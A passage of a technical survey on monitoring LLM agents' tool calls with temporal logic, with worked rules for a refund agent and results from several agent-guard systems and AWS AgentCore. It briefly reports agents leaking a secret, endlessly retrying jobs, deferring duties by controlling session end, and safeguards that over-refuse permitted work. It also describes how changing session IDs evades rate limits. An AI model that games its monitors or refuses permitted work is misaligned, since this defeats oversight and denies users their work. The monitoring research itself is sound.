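In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi published LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. It uses the same formulas, but each is either true or false on a finished trace, so closing the session turns every provisional verdict into a final one. In the table's example, the agent has complied if the session ends after the email, but has violated the rule if it ends after the last event. Even G(refund → F email) gets a verdict this way. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues note in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) that every rule on finite traces is monitorable if the monitor can observe the end.

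*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system that turns each LTLf rule about tool calls into an automaton. The automaton checks proposed calls during the session and grades the finished trace. The system blocks a call only if it would make a violation permanent. A rule that a trigger must eventually get a response stays undecided while the response is missing, and fails if the session ends without it. Xiao and colleagues prove that the live check and the final grading give the same verdict on safety rules. On other rules, an agent may pass every live check and still fail at the end, which is why Elkoussy and Perez's system judges such rules only after the run is over.

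Some verdicts therefore depend on when the retailer ends a session. Suppose the agent pays a refund on Monday afternoon and sends the email on Tuesday morning. The agent has violated G(refund → F email) if the session ends with Monday's conversation, but has complied if it ends when the customer's case closes. For a safety rule, ending the session later can add violations but never remove one, so an unapproved refund on Monday stays a violation whatever happens on Tuesday.

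If the agent decides when to close the session, it can leave an email unsent indefinitely without violating the rule. The retailer can prevent this by closing every session at midnight, but that imposes a deadline that leaves the agent only five minutes to send the email for a refund paid at 11:55 p.m.

Some formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F email requires emails to keep coming forever. On a finite one, it holds exactly when the last event is an email, because "eventually" at the last event can refer only to that event. The rule that the agent must never pay a refund directly after a failed search can be written as G(failed → X ¬refund) or G(failed → ¬X refund), which are equivalent on infinite traces. On finite traces, the retailer should use the second, because X ("next") requires a next event to exist. A session that ends with a failed search would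 therefore violate the first formula, although the agent has done nothing wrong.

### Building the automaton and what it costs

For small rules, a person can draw the automaton, as above. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that works for every LTL formula and reports each verdict at the earliest possible event. It uses Büchi automata, which read infinite traces and accept those that take the automaton through certain states infinitely often. A Büchi automaton may have several possible next states for the same event.

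1. Build one Büchi automaton for the rule and one for its negation.
2. In each, mark the states from which some infinite continuation is still acceptable.
3. Read the prefix with both automata, keeping track of all the states each could be in.
4. If the rule's automaton can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation satisfies the rule, so report a violation. If the same happens to the negation's automaton, report that the rule is satisfied. Otherwise report "undecided".

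For the rule ¬open U find, the rule's automaton has no available transition if the agent calls open before find, and the automaton for the rule's negation has none if the agent calls find first.

The first step can produce automata exponentially larger than the formula. A designer can also combine the two automata in advance into a single one with exactly one next state per event. This makes each step very fast, but the automaton can grow exponentially a second time. Kupferman and Vardi proved in 2001 that no construction avoids this in the worst case. Havelund and Peled explain Kupferman and Vardi's example in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*. A series of codes, each n bits long, must end with a code that appeared earlier, so the monitor has to remember which codes it has seen. There are 32 possible 5-bit codes and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets of them, and each set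 needs its own state.

However, storing one such set takes only 32 bits, so a program that computes states as it needs them avoids the second increase. The fast algorithm for past-time formulas doesn't avoid exponential growth altogether. As Havelund and Peled point out, its memory grows only in proportion to the formula's length, so a past-time formula for this rule would have to be exponentially long.

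Ordinary rules rarely come near the worst case. Bauer and colleagues found that, for the 54 monitorable formulas in their test, the number of states was roughly equal to the formula's length.

Researchers have also studied how hard it is to determine whether a rule is monitorable. Bauer placed the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Diekert and colleagues give that result only for rules supplied as Büchi automata. For LTL formulas, they report that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE and that exponential memory (EXPSPACE) is enough to solve it. Bollig still gives these two bounds in 2026.

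Havelund and Peled conclude that the LTL problem is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory, which would close the gap. But their proof assumes that a prefix can settle "eventually ψ" only if part of it settles ψ, which is not always true. For example, let ψ hold at an event if a is true there and p occurs infinitely often, or if a is false there and p occurs only finitely often. No prefix settles ψ, but if a is true at one event and false at the next, ψ must hold at one of the two, which settles "eventually ψ". The theorem may still be true, but it needs another proof.

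A retailer with short rules need not worry about any of this. A program can search the finished monitor for a reachable undecided state that has no path to a verdict. If it finds one, the rule isn't monitorable.

### Rewriting the formula instead

The monitor can use less computation by rewriting the formula instead of building the automaton. After each event, it replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. Suppose the rule is G(refund → F email) and the agent pays a refund. The formula becomes F email ∧ G(refund → F email), which means the agent must send an email at some point and keep obeying the rule. When the agent sends the email, F email becomes true and drops out, leaving the original formula.

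The method rests on equivalences that split a formula into a part about the present and a part about the future:

- F p is equivalent to p ∨ X F p.
- G p is equivalent to p ∧ X G p.
- p U q is equivalent to q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U q)).

At each event the monitor fills in the present part with "true" or "false", removes one X from the future part, and simplifies. If the formula reduces to "true" or "false", that is the final verdict. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* proves that these verdicts are always correct. The formula can grow as it accumulates duties. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues prove in *Program Monitoring with LTL in EAGLE* that a rule-based monitor of this general kind needs memory and time at most exponential in the size of the original formula. This is still much better than the worst case for a precomputed automaton.

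The drawback of rewriting is that some verdicts come late or never. Bauer and colleagues discuss two formulas with the same meaning, G p and G(p ∨ F false). Rewriting reduces G p to "false" as soon as p fails. With G(p ∨ F false), the same failure leaves F false, which can never come true but rewrites to itself at every event, so the monitor never reports the violation.

Conflicting rules can make a violation unavoidable before the agent has broken either one. Suppose a retailer's agent must email every customer who receives a refund but must never email a customer who has opted out. If a customer opts out and then receives a refund, the remaining formula contains both F email and G ¬email. No continuation can satisfy both, so the prefix is already bad, and an automaton for the combined rules would report it immediately. A monitor that only rewrites the formula would not detect the conflict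 until the agent sent the forbidden email or the session ended. Separate monitors for the two rules would also miss it, since each rule on its own can still be satisfied.

A monitor could look for such contradictions after every event, but Bauer, Küster and Vegliach show that deciding whether a prefix is good or bad is PSPACE-complete for LTL and undecidable for their logic with variables over data. Comparing the rules before the agent starts work is more practical. Xiao and colleagues' system searches its rule library for conflicts. After such a search, the retailer could decide whether a refund confirmation counts as an exception to the opt-out.

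### Competing definitions of "monitorable"

Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability for a rule together with a particular prefix, and later authors extended it to whole rules. Bauer and colleagues require that a verdict remain possible after every prefix. Aceto and colleagues think Pnueli and Zaks intended a weaker requirement, that a verdict be possible after at least one prefix.

The two readings disagree about a rule with a fallback. Suppose the agent must either find the customer before opening an order or eventually send a confirmation email after every refund: (¬open U find) ∨ G(refund → F email). If the agent finds the customer first, the rule is permanently satisfied. If it opens an order first, the verdict depends on the refund clause, which can't be decided while the agent is still working. The rule is therefore monitorable on the weaker reading but not on the stronger one. A tool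 built on the stronger reading would reject the rule, even though a monitor would give a useful answer in most sessions.

Havelund and Peled call such rules weakly monitorable and suggest using them anyway. They classify rules by whether a monitor can always, sometimes or never detect a violation from a finite prefix, and do the same for satisfaction. Their algorithms also track which verdicts are still possible during the run, so the monitor can stop once none is. In the fallback example, it would stop as soon as the agent opened an order without a find.

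Aceto and colleagues rank definitions of monitorability by how much they guarantee the user. The weakest requires only that a monitor never give a wrong verdict, which is possible for any rule because the monitor can give no verdict at all. The next requires that the monitor reach a verdict on at least one trace, and the one after that requires that a verdict still be possible after every prefix. Stronger definitions require the monitor to detect every violation, or every satisfaction. Provisional verdicts such as "currently violated" make every rule monitorable in a sense, but they don't guarantee that a final verdict will ever come.

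A retailer that wants to stop bad payments needs a guarantee that the monitor will detect every violation, and the rules that allow this guarantee are exactly the safety rules. An auditor who reads finished traces can check any rule that LTLf can express, as long as someone has defined in advance where each session ends.

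## Writing ordering rules and conditional permissions

Most rules about the order of an agent's actions can be written as "always" followed by a condition on the present and past, which makes them safety rules.

### Common patterns

| Pattern | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Never delete an order | G ¬delete |
| Precedence | Find the customer before opening an order | G(open → O find) |
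| Absence afterwards | Never edit an order after refunding it | G(edit → ¬O refund) |
| Mutual exclusion | Refund or replace, but not both | G ¬(O refund ∧ O replace) |
| Not again until | After a refund, pay no other until an email has gone out | G(refund → ¬Y(¬email S refund)) |
| Response | Confirm every refund by email before closing the session | G(close → ¬(¬email S refund)) |

The last two formulas both contain ¬email S refund, which is true when an email is due, meaning that the agent has paid a refund and sent no email since. The fifth rule forbids a refund if an email was due at the preceding event. On the trace refund, email, refund, refund, the second refund complies because an email came just before it, and the third violates the rule. Without Y ("previously"), the formula would forbid every refund, because a refund makes ¬email S refund true at its own event.

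With the deadline left out, the response formula makes the notice rule a safety rule by requiring the duty to be met before the closing event. *MENTOR* uses its "done" call this way.

Other rule languages have similar patterns. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) provides the predicates Before and After. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that vendors supply to agents. The monitor's rule language has six ready-made forms. Four are absence, precedence, response, and response within a set number of events. The other two are "until", which forbids an action between a trigger and a later event that clears it, and "resolve", which applies only to the final version of something, so a spreadsheet may contain errors in drafts but not on delivery.

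One action can also have several prerequisites. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, a benchmark of whether agents follow procedures, combine them in three ways. Their examples come from a motor vehicle office:

- And: to schedule a driving test, the user must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. G(schedule → (O age ∧ O knowledge)).
- Or: to prove identity, the user gives a password or a social security number. G(identify → (O password ∨ O number)).
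- Chain: to renew insurance, the agent first verifies that the user has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle is insured. G(renew → O(insured ∧ O registered)).

If the agent makes the two insurance checks in the wrong order, it violates the chain formula but would satisfy an "and" formula.

### Checking a condition before each call

Some systems write precedence with future operators instead. *MENTOR* uses the "weak until" operator, W. The formula ¬open W find means that the agent opens nothing until it finds the customer, and opens nothing at all if it never finds the customer. This is equivalent to G(open → O find) as long as no single event is both an open and a find. More generally, *In and out of temporal logic* (Pnueli and Zuck, 1993) shows that formulas with past operators can be translated into formulas with only future ones.

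The past-time form is still more convenient for checking a proposed call. Everything after "always" concerns the call itself and events the monitor has already read, so the monitor can evaluate the rule before the call runs. Past-time rules also work for conversations. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which turns an exchange with a language model into a trace and checks such rules on it.

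A past-time rule also helps after a blocked call. Suppose the agent tries to refund $180 without approval, and the monitor blocks the attempt but records it as a refund. The formula G(refund → O approve) is now permanently violated. A monitor that blocks calls whenever the formula is violated would then block every later call, including a refund that the manager has since approved. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that this behavior is not evidence that the later requests are unsafe. The gate should check only whether the current request is permitted, given what has actually happened. With a past-time rule, it drops the G and tests O approve at each proposed refund. A separate audit monitor can keep the whole formula and record the attempt. Ferrando warns against resetting the monitor after each rejection, because a reset may erase an approval or its withdrawal.

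### An approval that serves once

The identification rule needs only "once", because one identification covers any number of later actions. The approval rule needs more, because each approval covers only one refund. Let "large" stand for a refund over $100. The first attempt at a formula is G(large → O approve), the form that Kekatos and colleagues used in their tests. The second is G(large → Y(¬large S approve)), which allows a large refund only if a manager approved something earlier and the agent has paid no other large refund since.

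| Event | O approve | Y(¬large S approve) |
|---|---|---|
| approve | | |
| refund $180 | true | true |
| refund $150 | true | false |
| approve | | |
| refund $120 | true | true |

The first formula accepts the whole trace. The second reports a violation at the $150 refund, because the $180 refund had already used the approval. The monitor still needs only one bit of memory. An approval sets the bit to 1, and a large refund tests it and then sets it back to 0. If the manager can also withdraw an approval, the condition becomes Y((¬large ∧ ¬withdraw) S approve), and a withdrawal also sets the bit to 0.

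The formula is stricter than the retailer's rule when the manager approves two refunds in a row and the agent then pays both. The second payment counts as a violation because one bit cannot record two unused approvals. The formula is also too lenient, since an approval for order 4021 would permit a refund on any other order. Tying each approval to its own order solves both problems but requires variables.

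As with the total rule, a blocked attempt must not count as a refund. Otherwise an agent that first proposed the wrong card would need a new approval to correct it. The retailer can let only completed payments use up an approval: G(large → Y(¬paid S approve)), where "paid" marks a large refund that went through. But the agent might then send two refund calls at once, and both would pass the check before either result arrived. Ferrando notes that simultaneous operations need a check and release that nothing can interrupt. Here the monitor could hold the second call until the first has a result.

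### Permissions, exceptions and roles

"The agent may refund shipping costs" is a permission. No trace can violate it, because the agent complies whether or not it refunds them. A permission changes a monitor's verdicts only if something would otherwise forbid the action.

Under deny by default, the agent may make a call only if some permission covers it. If "small" means a refund of at most $100 and "approved" means the single-use condition above, the refund permissions become G(refund → (small ∨ approved)). Each further permission adds another "or". If the retailer also permits refunds for recalled products, the formula becomes G(refund → (small ∨ approved ∨ recalled)). Under allow by default, the same exception goes to the left of the outer arrow, and the formula is G((large ∧ ¬recalled) → approved).

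Prohibitions that override permissions need more care. Suppose nobody may refund an order under fraud investigation, but the legal department sometimes orders a refund. Two conditions are possible:

- ¬fraud ∧ (ordered ∨ small ∨ approved)
- ordered ∨ (¬fraud ∧ (small ∨ approved))

The two versions of the rule differ only when the legal department orders a refund on an order under investigation, which the first blocks and the second allows. A written policy may not mention this case, so someone at the retailer has to decide it before the monitor can run.

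If each rule has its own monitor, the company must decide how to combine their verdicts. Ferrando's system offers three methods. Deny-overrides blocks the call if any monitor rejects it, the unanimous method requires every monitor to permit it, and the priority method uses the verdict of the highest-priority monitor. The company also chooses whether to block the call (fail-closed) or allow it (fail-open) when a required monitor gives no usable verdict.

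Roles are also predicates, but a rule must specify when the role has to hold. O(approve ∧ manager) requires the approver to have been a manager when they approved, and it stays true if that person later changes jobs. If the role must be current, the log can record grants and revocations. G(refund → (¬revoke S grant)) then allows refunds only while the agent holds the role.

A deny-by-default policy forbids anything its author forgot to permit. Li, Chen and colleagues compared VIGIL with Progent, which they set up as a list of permitted tool calls. Progent flagged 47 of 80 harmless runs, each time because the list was missing a harmless call. The agents in those runs used command lines and scripts, where nobody can list every safe command. The refund agent has five tools, so the retailer can list what it may do with each.

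### Finding rules that conflict

Suppose the retailer adds a privacy rule that the agent may look up a customer only after opening an order. This rule is G(find → O open), and the identification rule is G(open → O find). Consider the first time the agent opens an order. The identification rule requires an earlier find, and the privacy rule requires an open before that find. But no open can come before the first one, so the agent can never open an order or look anyone up.

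A program that only checks whether some trace satisfies both formulas would miss this conflict, because a session in which the agent takes neither action satisfies both. The program has to test whether any trace satisfies G(open → O find) ∧ G(find → O open) ∧ F open, where F open requires the agent to do its job. No trace does, so the rules conflict. The retailer should repeat the test for every action it expects the agent to perform.

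With dozens of rules, the designer also needs to know which ones cause the conflict. One method is to remove the rules one at a time and put a rule back only if removing it makes the conflict disappear. The rules that remain form a minimal conflicting set, called an unsatisfiable core. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, lists all such sets. It writes each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment ("the approval service works") and a guarantee about the agent ("it refunds only within the authorized limit"), then tests whether all the assumptions and guarantees can hold together. If the assumptions in a conflicting set already exclude one another, ContrAgent doesn't report a conflict, because those rules never apply at the same time. Like the simple test, this one can miss conflicts. If the triggering action appears only inside a guarantee, an agent that never performs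 it satisfies all the rules, so the designer has to add the action to the test.

Conflicts also occur in published rules. Li, Chen and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills from vendors and public catalogs, and confirmed violations in 34 of the 44 runs it flagged. In a package from Cloudflare, an example in the instructions broke the package's own rule on handling secrets, and the agent passed a secret through the command shell. NVIDIA acknowledged that its instructions set no limit on retries, which led an agent to keep resubmitting jobs to expensive processors.

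### What temporal logic cannot count

Some simple rules cannot be written in LTL, even when they involve no data. On finite traces, LTL defines exactly the star-free languages, where a language is a set of traces. Regular expressions build these sets from events using alternatives, sequence and unlimited repetition, which is written with a star. Star-free expressions cannot use the star but can use "not". For example, "never delete" is star-free because it means "not (anything, then delete, then anything)", where "anything" is "not the empty set".

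"Every second refund is audited" is not star-free. Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983) proved the equivalent result for the property that p is true at every even position. Applied to audits, the proof considers sessions that consist only of refunds, all audited except one. Let i be the number of refunds before the unaudited one. The rule allows the session when i is even and forbids it when i is odd. Wolper showed by induction that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value for every i greater than n. Each "next" moves one step forward, while "always", "eventually" and "until" can be used to refer to the unaudited refund but not to specify how far away it is. Every formula is therefore wrong for either i = n + 1 or i = n + 2.

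A formula that requires audited and unaudited refunds to alternate is too strict. It would be violated if the retailer audited every refund, which the original rule allows.

A finite automaton can check the rule with one bit that flips at each refund. A regular expression can also check it by repeating "any refund, then an audited refund" and allowing one more refund at the end. Wolper also extended temporal logic with operators defined by grammars, so that it can express everything regular expressions can define, and deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is still in PSPACE. In practice, the retailer can have the program that writes the log number the refunds, then write the rule as G(even → audited), where "even" marks a refund with an even number.

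Numbering does not help a finite automaton track nested delegations of unlimited depth. Suppose each agent that delegates a task must receive a report before it reports to its own delegator. After ten delegations in a row, ten reports are due. Within the first k delegations, an automaton with k states must be in the same state at two different depths, counting the start as depth zero. It then treats the two depths alike, although they require different numbers of reports. The same argument shows that no finite automaton can allow exactly as many refunds as approvals when the number of unused approvals is unlimited.

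A counter is enough if only the number of reports matters. If each report must also go to the right agent, the monitor needs a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) runs company procedures on such a stack machine. If a company limits delegation to five levels, a finite automaton is enough.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in a monitor

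A company could put its rules in the agent's prompt instead of writing them as temporal-logic monitors. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of AgentOrca with 167 tools in seven customer-service domains, such as banking, hotels and healthcare. Each task is a request that the domain's procedures either permit or forbid. Xiao and colleagues used 40 tasks per domain and Google's gemini-2.5-flash as the agent. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

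| Condition | Success | Safety | Median added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent's monitors | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

When ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the attempt from the monitored trace and tells the agent which rule applies and, where possible, what to do first. The agent can then try again. Most of the other two safeguards' failures were refusals of permitted work.

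The difference grew with the number of rules per task. Each cell gives success and safety in percent:

| Rules per task | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 93/79 | 82/44 | 84/29 | 90/10 | 100/0 |
| Rules in the prompt | 87/100 | 62/98 | 73/83 | 48/90 | 18/84 |
| Judging model | 68/100 | 26/98 | 12/100 | 12/100 | 6/96 |
| Monitors | 78/100 | 77/100 | 86/100 | 83/92 | 100/100 |

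The prompt did better than the monitors with one or two rules, but with ten or more, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. Switching to a weaker model, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, lowered the prompt's safety from 94% to 45%. The monitors' safety stayed at 98%, although success with monitors dropped from 90% to 68%.

These results favor monitors for two reasons. ContrAgent compiled SOPBench's rules from an existing tree of conditions, so the experiment does not test the translation of vague prose. Two of the three authors belong to Sponsio Labs, a company that develops this kind of software, and ContrAgent grew out of its product.

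Xiao and colleagues also replayed the rules over recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. False alarms stayed at or below 4.5% for every model, but the rules caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs overall. The lowest detection rate, 54.7%, was for gemini-2.5-flash, the model that reached 98% safety in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in what the rules cover. The 98% figure may therefore overstate how fully the library covers SOPBench's procedures.

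### Detecting violations and guiding the agent

VIGIL, by Li, Chen and colleagues, concentrates on recognizing violations, while MENTOR emphasizes a different problem. In VIGIL, a language model drafts the rules for each run, using only the actions and arguments that occur in it, and a solver then decides whether the run complies. In the main test of 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations (95.8%) and flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs (10%). Some errors came from the drafting. One rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. Some violations happened inside a script, so they never appeared in the trace.

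MENTOR's developers found that a guard can correctly block a request and still leave the task unfinished. In one task, the user asked for a business-class flight that company rules did not allow. AgentSpec, an existing rule-based guard, blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in 5 of those the agent booked nothing. MENTOR instructs the agent to book economy instead.

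MENTOR finds such advice by treating the rules as a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which chooses results. It works out in advance which calls break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and which bring the agent closer to finishing. Under the earlier opt-out rule, for example, the agent would have to send any refund confirmation before recording the opt-out.

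On AgentOrca's banking tasks, MENTOR's advice raised the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts from 37% to 80% for Qwen3, a small open model, and from 82% to 90% for the stronger Qwen3.6. On a set of retail tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26%. The advice works only if the agent follows it, and the small model Llama 3.1 sometimes kept repeating blocked calls. Yu and colleagues also found that the benefit of guidance during a run depends on the model's ability. Rewriting the procedures as pseudo-code was safer because it never significantly hurt any of their six models, and it added up to 16 points on SOPBench.

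The two groups also disagree about AgentSpec. Li, Chen and colleagues say it checks one pending action at a time, and in their test it caught 47.2% of the violations. MENTOR's developers report that AgentSpec rules can use earlier calls and results, and that AgentSpec correctly held back a software installation until the agent had run the required check. Each group produced its own AgentSpec rules, so the 47.2% partly reflects how Li, Chen and colleagues wrote theirs and is weak evidence of what AgentSpec could do with better ones.

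## Deadlines, rate limits and running totals

The notice rule uses a period of 24 hours and the total rule one of 30 days, but the temporal operators introduced so far describe only the order of events. Metric temporal logic attaches a time window to each operator, so every event in the trace needs a timestamp. O[≤24h] consent means someone consented within the past 24 hours, and F[≤24h] email means an email follows within the next 24 hours.

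### Windows on the past

A rule might let an agent export a customer's data only if the customer has consented in the last 24 hours, written G(export → O[≤24h] consent). The monitor can check this as soon as the agent proposes an export, because the rule depends only on past events. An export that was acceptable earlier becomes a violation once the consent is more than 24 hours old, and a new consent makes it acceptable again.

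Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, also put a time window on "since". In p S[≤24h] q, the window limits only the age of q. If customers can withdraw their consent, the condition for an export becomes ¬withdraw S[≤24h] consent, which fails after a withdrawal or once the consent is more than 24 hours old.

### Windows on the future

The notice rule requires an email within 24 hours after each refund: G(refund → F[≤24h] email). The monitor can't reach a verdict on a refund until the email is sent or the 24 hours run out, and nothing in the agent's trace marks the end of the 24 hours.

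A designer might try to avoid the wait by rewriting the rule with past operators, as Hublet and colleagues do for a law that gives a public registry 30 days to notify its users. Adapted to the refund agent, their formula becomes G ¬(¬email S[>24h] refund), which means that no refund is ever more than 24 hours old with no email since. The monitor can evaluate this at every event, but not between events.

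Suppose the agent pays a refund at 3 p.m. on Monday, so the email is due by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The table shows when each version of the rule produces a report if the monitor runs only when the agent does something:

| What the agent does next | Future formula | Past formula |
|---|---|---|
| Emails at 10 a.m. Tuesday | no violation | no violation |
| Opens an order at 9 a.m. Wednesday, emails at 10 a.m. | violation reported 9 a.m. Wednesday | violation reported 9 a.m. Wednesday |
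| Emails at 10 a.m. Wednesday | violation reported 10 a.m. Wednesday | never reported |
| Nothing | never reported | never reported |

In the third row, the past formula misses an email that is 19 hours late. The monitor doesn't run during those 19 hours, when "no email since the refund" is still true. By the time it next runs, the email has arrived and the condition is false.

A timer can fix this by adding an entry to the trace, called a clock event. If the timer is set for one second after 3 p.m. on Tuesday, both formulas report the violation at that moment in each of the last three rows. An hourly timer would also work, though the past formula could still fail to report an email that arrived a few minutes late, between two ticks. The monitor may need to wait slightly longer before reporting, in case an email sent at 2:59 takes a minute to reach the log. Reporting a missed deadline is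 easier than getting the agent to meet it, which requires enforcement.

Clock ticks can interfere with rules about adjacent events. The rule G(failed → ¬X refund) forbids a refund directly after a failed search, but a tick between the two would hide the violation. Such rules should skip ticks.

### Counting and adding

Temporal operators can test whether something has happened, but they don't include arithmetic. A designer can express a small count by nesting them. For example, O(refund ∧ Y O(refund ∧ Y O refund)) is true once the agent has paid three refunds. A limit of fifty calls would need fifty levels of nesting.

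Time windows make counting harder, because an inner window is measured from an earlier event and not from the present. For example, O[≤6h](refund ∧ Y O[≤6h] refund) is true when the refunds were five and ten hours ago, so it doesn't express "two refunds in the last six hours". For a running total, the formula would also have to list the combinations of amounts that exceed the limit.

Aggregation operators do the arithmetic directly. Let refund(c, a, n) stand for refund number n, of a dollars, to customer c. To check the total rule, the monitor takes three steps at each refund:

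1. Find every combination of c, a and n for which O[≤30 days] refund(c, a, n) is true.
2. Add up the amounts for each customer.
3. Report a violation if the customer receiving the present refund has a sum above $500.

The refund number, n, is not summed, but it keeps otherwise identical refunds separate. The first step produces a set, which contains each combination of values only once. Without n, two $150 refunds to the same customer would be a single entry, and the monitor would add $150 instead of $300.

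"Once" includes the present event, so this version counts the refund that the agent is asking to pay. A monitor could instead add up only the earlier refunds. Here are both versions on four refunds to one customer, assuming that the agent pays whatever the monitor allows:

| Proposed refund | Total with the pending refund | Decision | Total of earlier refunds only | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
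| June 1, $200 | $200 | pay | $0 | pay |
| June 12, $180 | $380 | pay | $200 | pay |
| June 20, $150 | $530 | block | $380 | pay |
| July 5, $300 | $480 | pay | $330 | pay |

By July 5 the first refund is 34 days old and no longer counts. The version that ignores the pending refund allows all four, and the customer receives $630 between June 12 and July 5. If the rule limited the number of refunds, the retailer could correct for this by lowering the limit by one. But a rule that limits their total value has to include the pending amount, because it is different each time.

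Refunds in progress cause a similar problem. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at almost the same time, under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the monitor checks the third request, and all three go through. If the rule adds up requests, the monitor blocks the third.

Adding up requests also causes an error, because a refund that the bank rejects would still use up the customer's allowance. The retailer can avoid both errors by replacing the formula in the first step with ¬failed(n) S[≤30 days] refund(c, a, n). This selects the refunds the agent has requested in the last 30 days that have not failed since.

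### Three timed rules in MonPoly

Kekatos and colleagues ran three timed rules through MonPoly, the monitor developed by Basin and colleagues. Since the recorded attacks contain no times, Kekatos and colleagues wrote short logs for the purpose:

| Rule | Log, with times in hours | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Export only with a consent from the last 24 hours | consent 0, export 12, export 48, consent 50, export 60 | export at 48 |
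| Operate a device at most twice in 6 hours | operations at 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40 | operation at 5 |
| Execute only with an authorization from the last 8 hours | authorization 0, execute 6, execute 40, authorization 44, execute 48 | execute at 40 |

The second rule uses MonPoly's counting operator, and each operation in the log has a serial number so that repeated operations count separately. MonPoly also found all six violations in a longer log of 20 events in a building. One of these broke only a time limit, because a compressor started four hours after a damper had opened and the rule allowed three.

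These tests show that the language can express such rules and that MonPoly evaluates them as intended. They cannot be used to estimate how often agents break timed rules or how many false alarms a company should expect, because the logs did not come from a working agent.

Kekatos and colleagues describe a valid consent as less than 24 hours old, but their formula uses the window [0, 24], which also accepts a consent exactly 24 hours old. No export in the log happens exactly 24 hours after consent, so the test could not reveal the difference. Test logs for a deadline should include an event just before the limit, one exactly on it and one just after.

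### Dogwood and AgentCore

AWS brought these operators into a commercial product in August 2026 with its rule language, Dogwood. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in part of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which MonPoly also uses and which has time windows and variables over data. "Formerly within 1h" corresponds to O[≤1h] and "since within 1h" to S[≤1h], while "count" and "sum" are aggregations. Before each call, the interpreter evaluates the condition on the event history and passes the result as an extra field of the request to Cedar, which makes the decision.

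AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains how to write such rules for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the company's agent platform. AgentCore records a "request" event when it authorizes a call, a "response" event when the tool succeeds, and an "error" event when a rule denies the call or the tool fails. Rule writers have to choose the right kind of event, and it is easy to choose wrong because the history includes the request being evaluated.

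AWS's cool-down example forbids a transfer if another transfer completed in the last minute. If the rule looked for requests instead of responses, each transfer would match its own request, and AgentCore would never allow one. A budget rule needs the opposite choice. AWS's example adds up requests over five minutes and forbids a transfer when the total reaches $3,000, so two transfers of $1,000 go through and the third does not. (The retailer's limit is "at most $500", so its rule should forbid a refund only when the total exceeds $500.)

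For single-use approvals, AWS uses "since within" to require that no transfer has completed since an approval in the last hour. This is the earlier formula for large refunds with an expiry time added, and it has the same weakness when an agent sends two transfers at once. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* mentions that a session can have only one authorization request at a time. The checks therefore run one after the other, but AgentCore can finish both before the first transfer completes. The documentation advises developers to wait for each response before sending a call that depends on it.

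### Sessions and the 24-hour history

AWS limits each time window to 24 hours, each rule to three temporal operators, and each set of rules to 25 temporal rules. AgentCore deletes events older than 24 hours. A rule can use only the history of the current session, which the application identifies by sending an ID with every request.

A new session ID starts with an empty history. A caller who has used up a limit of three transfers can make three more by changing the ID, and AWS warns that such limits won't stop a determined caller. The retailer's own software should choose the ID, and the agent should not be able to change it. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced separate rate limiting in the gateway, the service that all these calls pass through, alongside temporal policies.

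AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends one session per conversation for most uses, and one lasting session ID per user for daily budgets. With a lasting ID, the count covers all of a user's conversations, but together they can make only one authorization request at a time. AWS's launch article advises keeping sessions narrow for that reason. Sessions also expire after 24 hours without activity.

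The launch article and the documentation disagree about requests that arrive without an ID. According to the article, AgentCore generates an ID, which would give the request an empty history. According to the documentation, AgentCore rejects the request if any temporal rules are in force. Rejection is safer, but a company should test which behavior it gets.

When a company adds or updates a temporal rule, AgentCore ends the active sessions, and each one has to start again with no recorded history. This is simple and avoids judging old events by new rules, but an approval given a minute before the change is lost.

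Hublet and colleagues study when a monitor can switch rules and continue using only the information it has already stored. Shortening the registry's deadline from 30 days to 15 is always possible, because the monitor already tracks the age of each unreported action up to 30 days. Lengthening it from 15 days to 30 may not be. Once an action is more than 15 days old, a monitor for the shorter deadline needs to store only that it is overdue, which isn't enough to distinguish 16 days from 40. For past-time rules, a program can determine in advance whether a given change is possible, but this can take a great deal of computation when the rules have time windows.

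### Which of the eight rules fit

| Rule | In AgentCore | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | yes | "formerly within" |
| Approval | mostly | "since within", but approvals expire after 24 hours at the latest |
| Notice | no | conditions look only backward |
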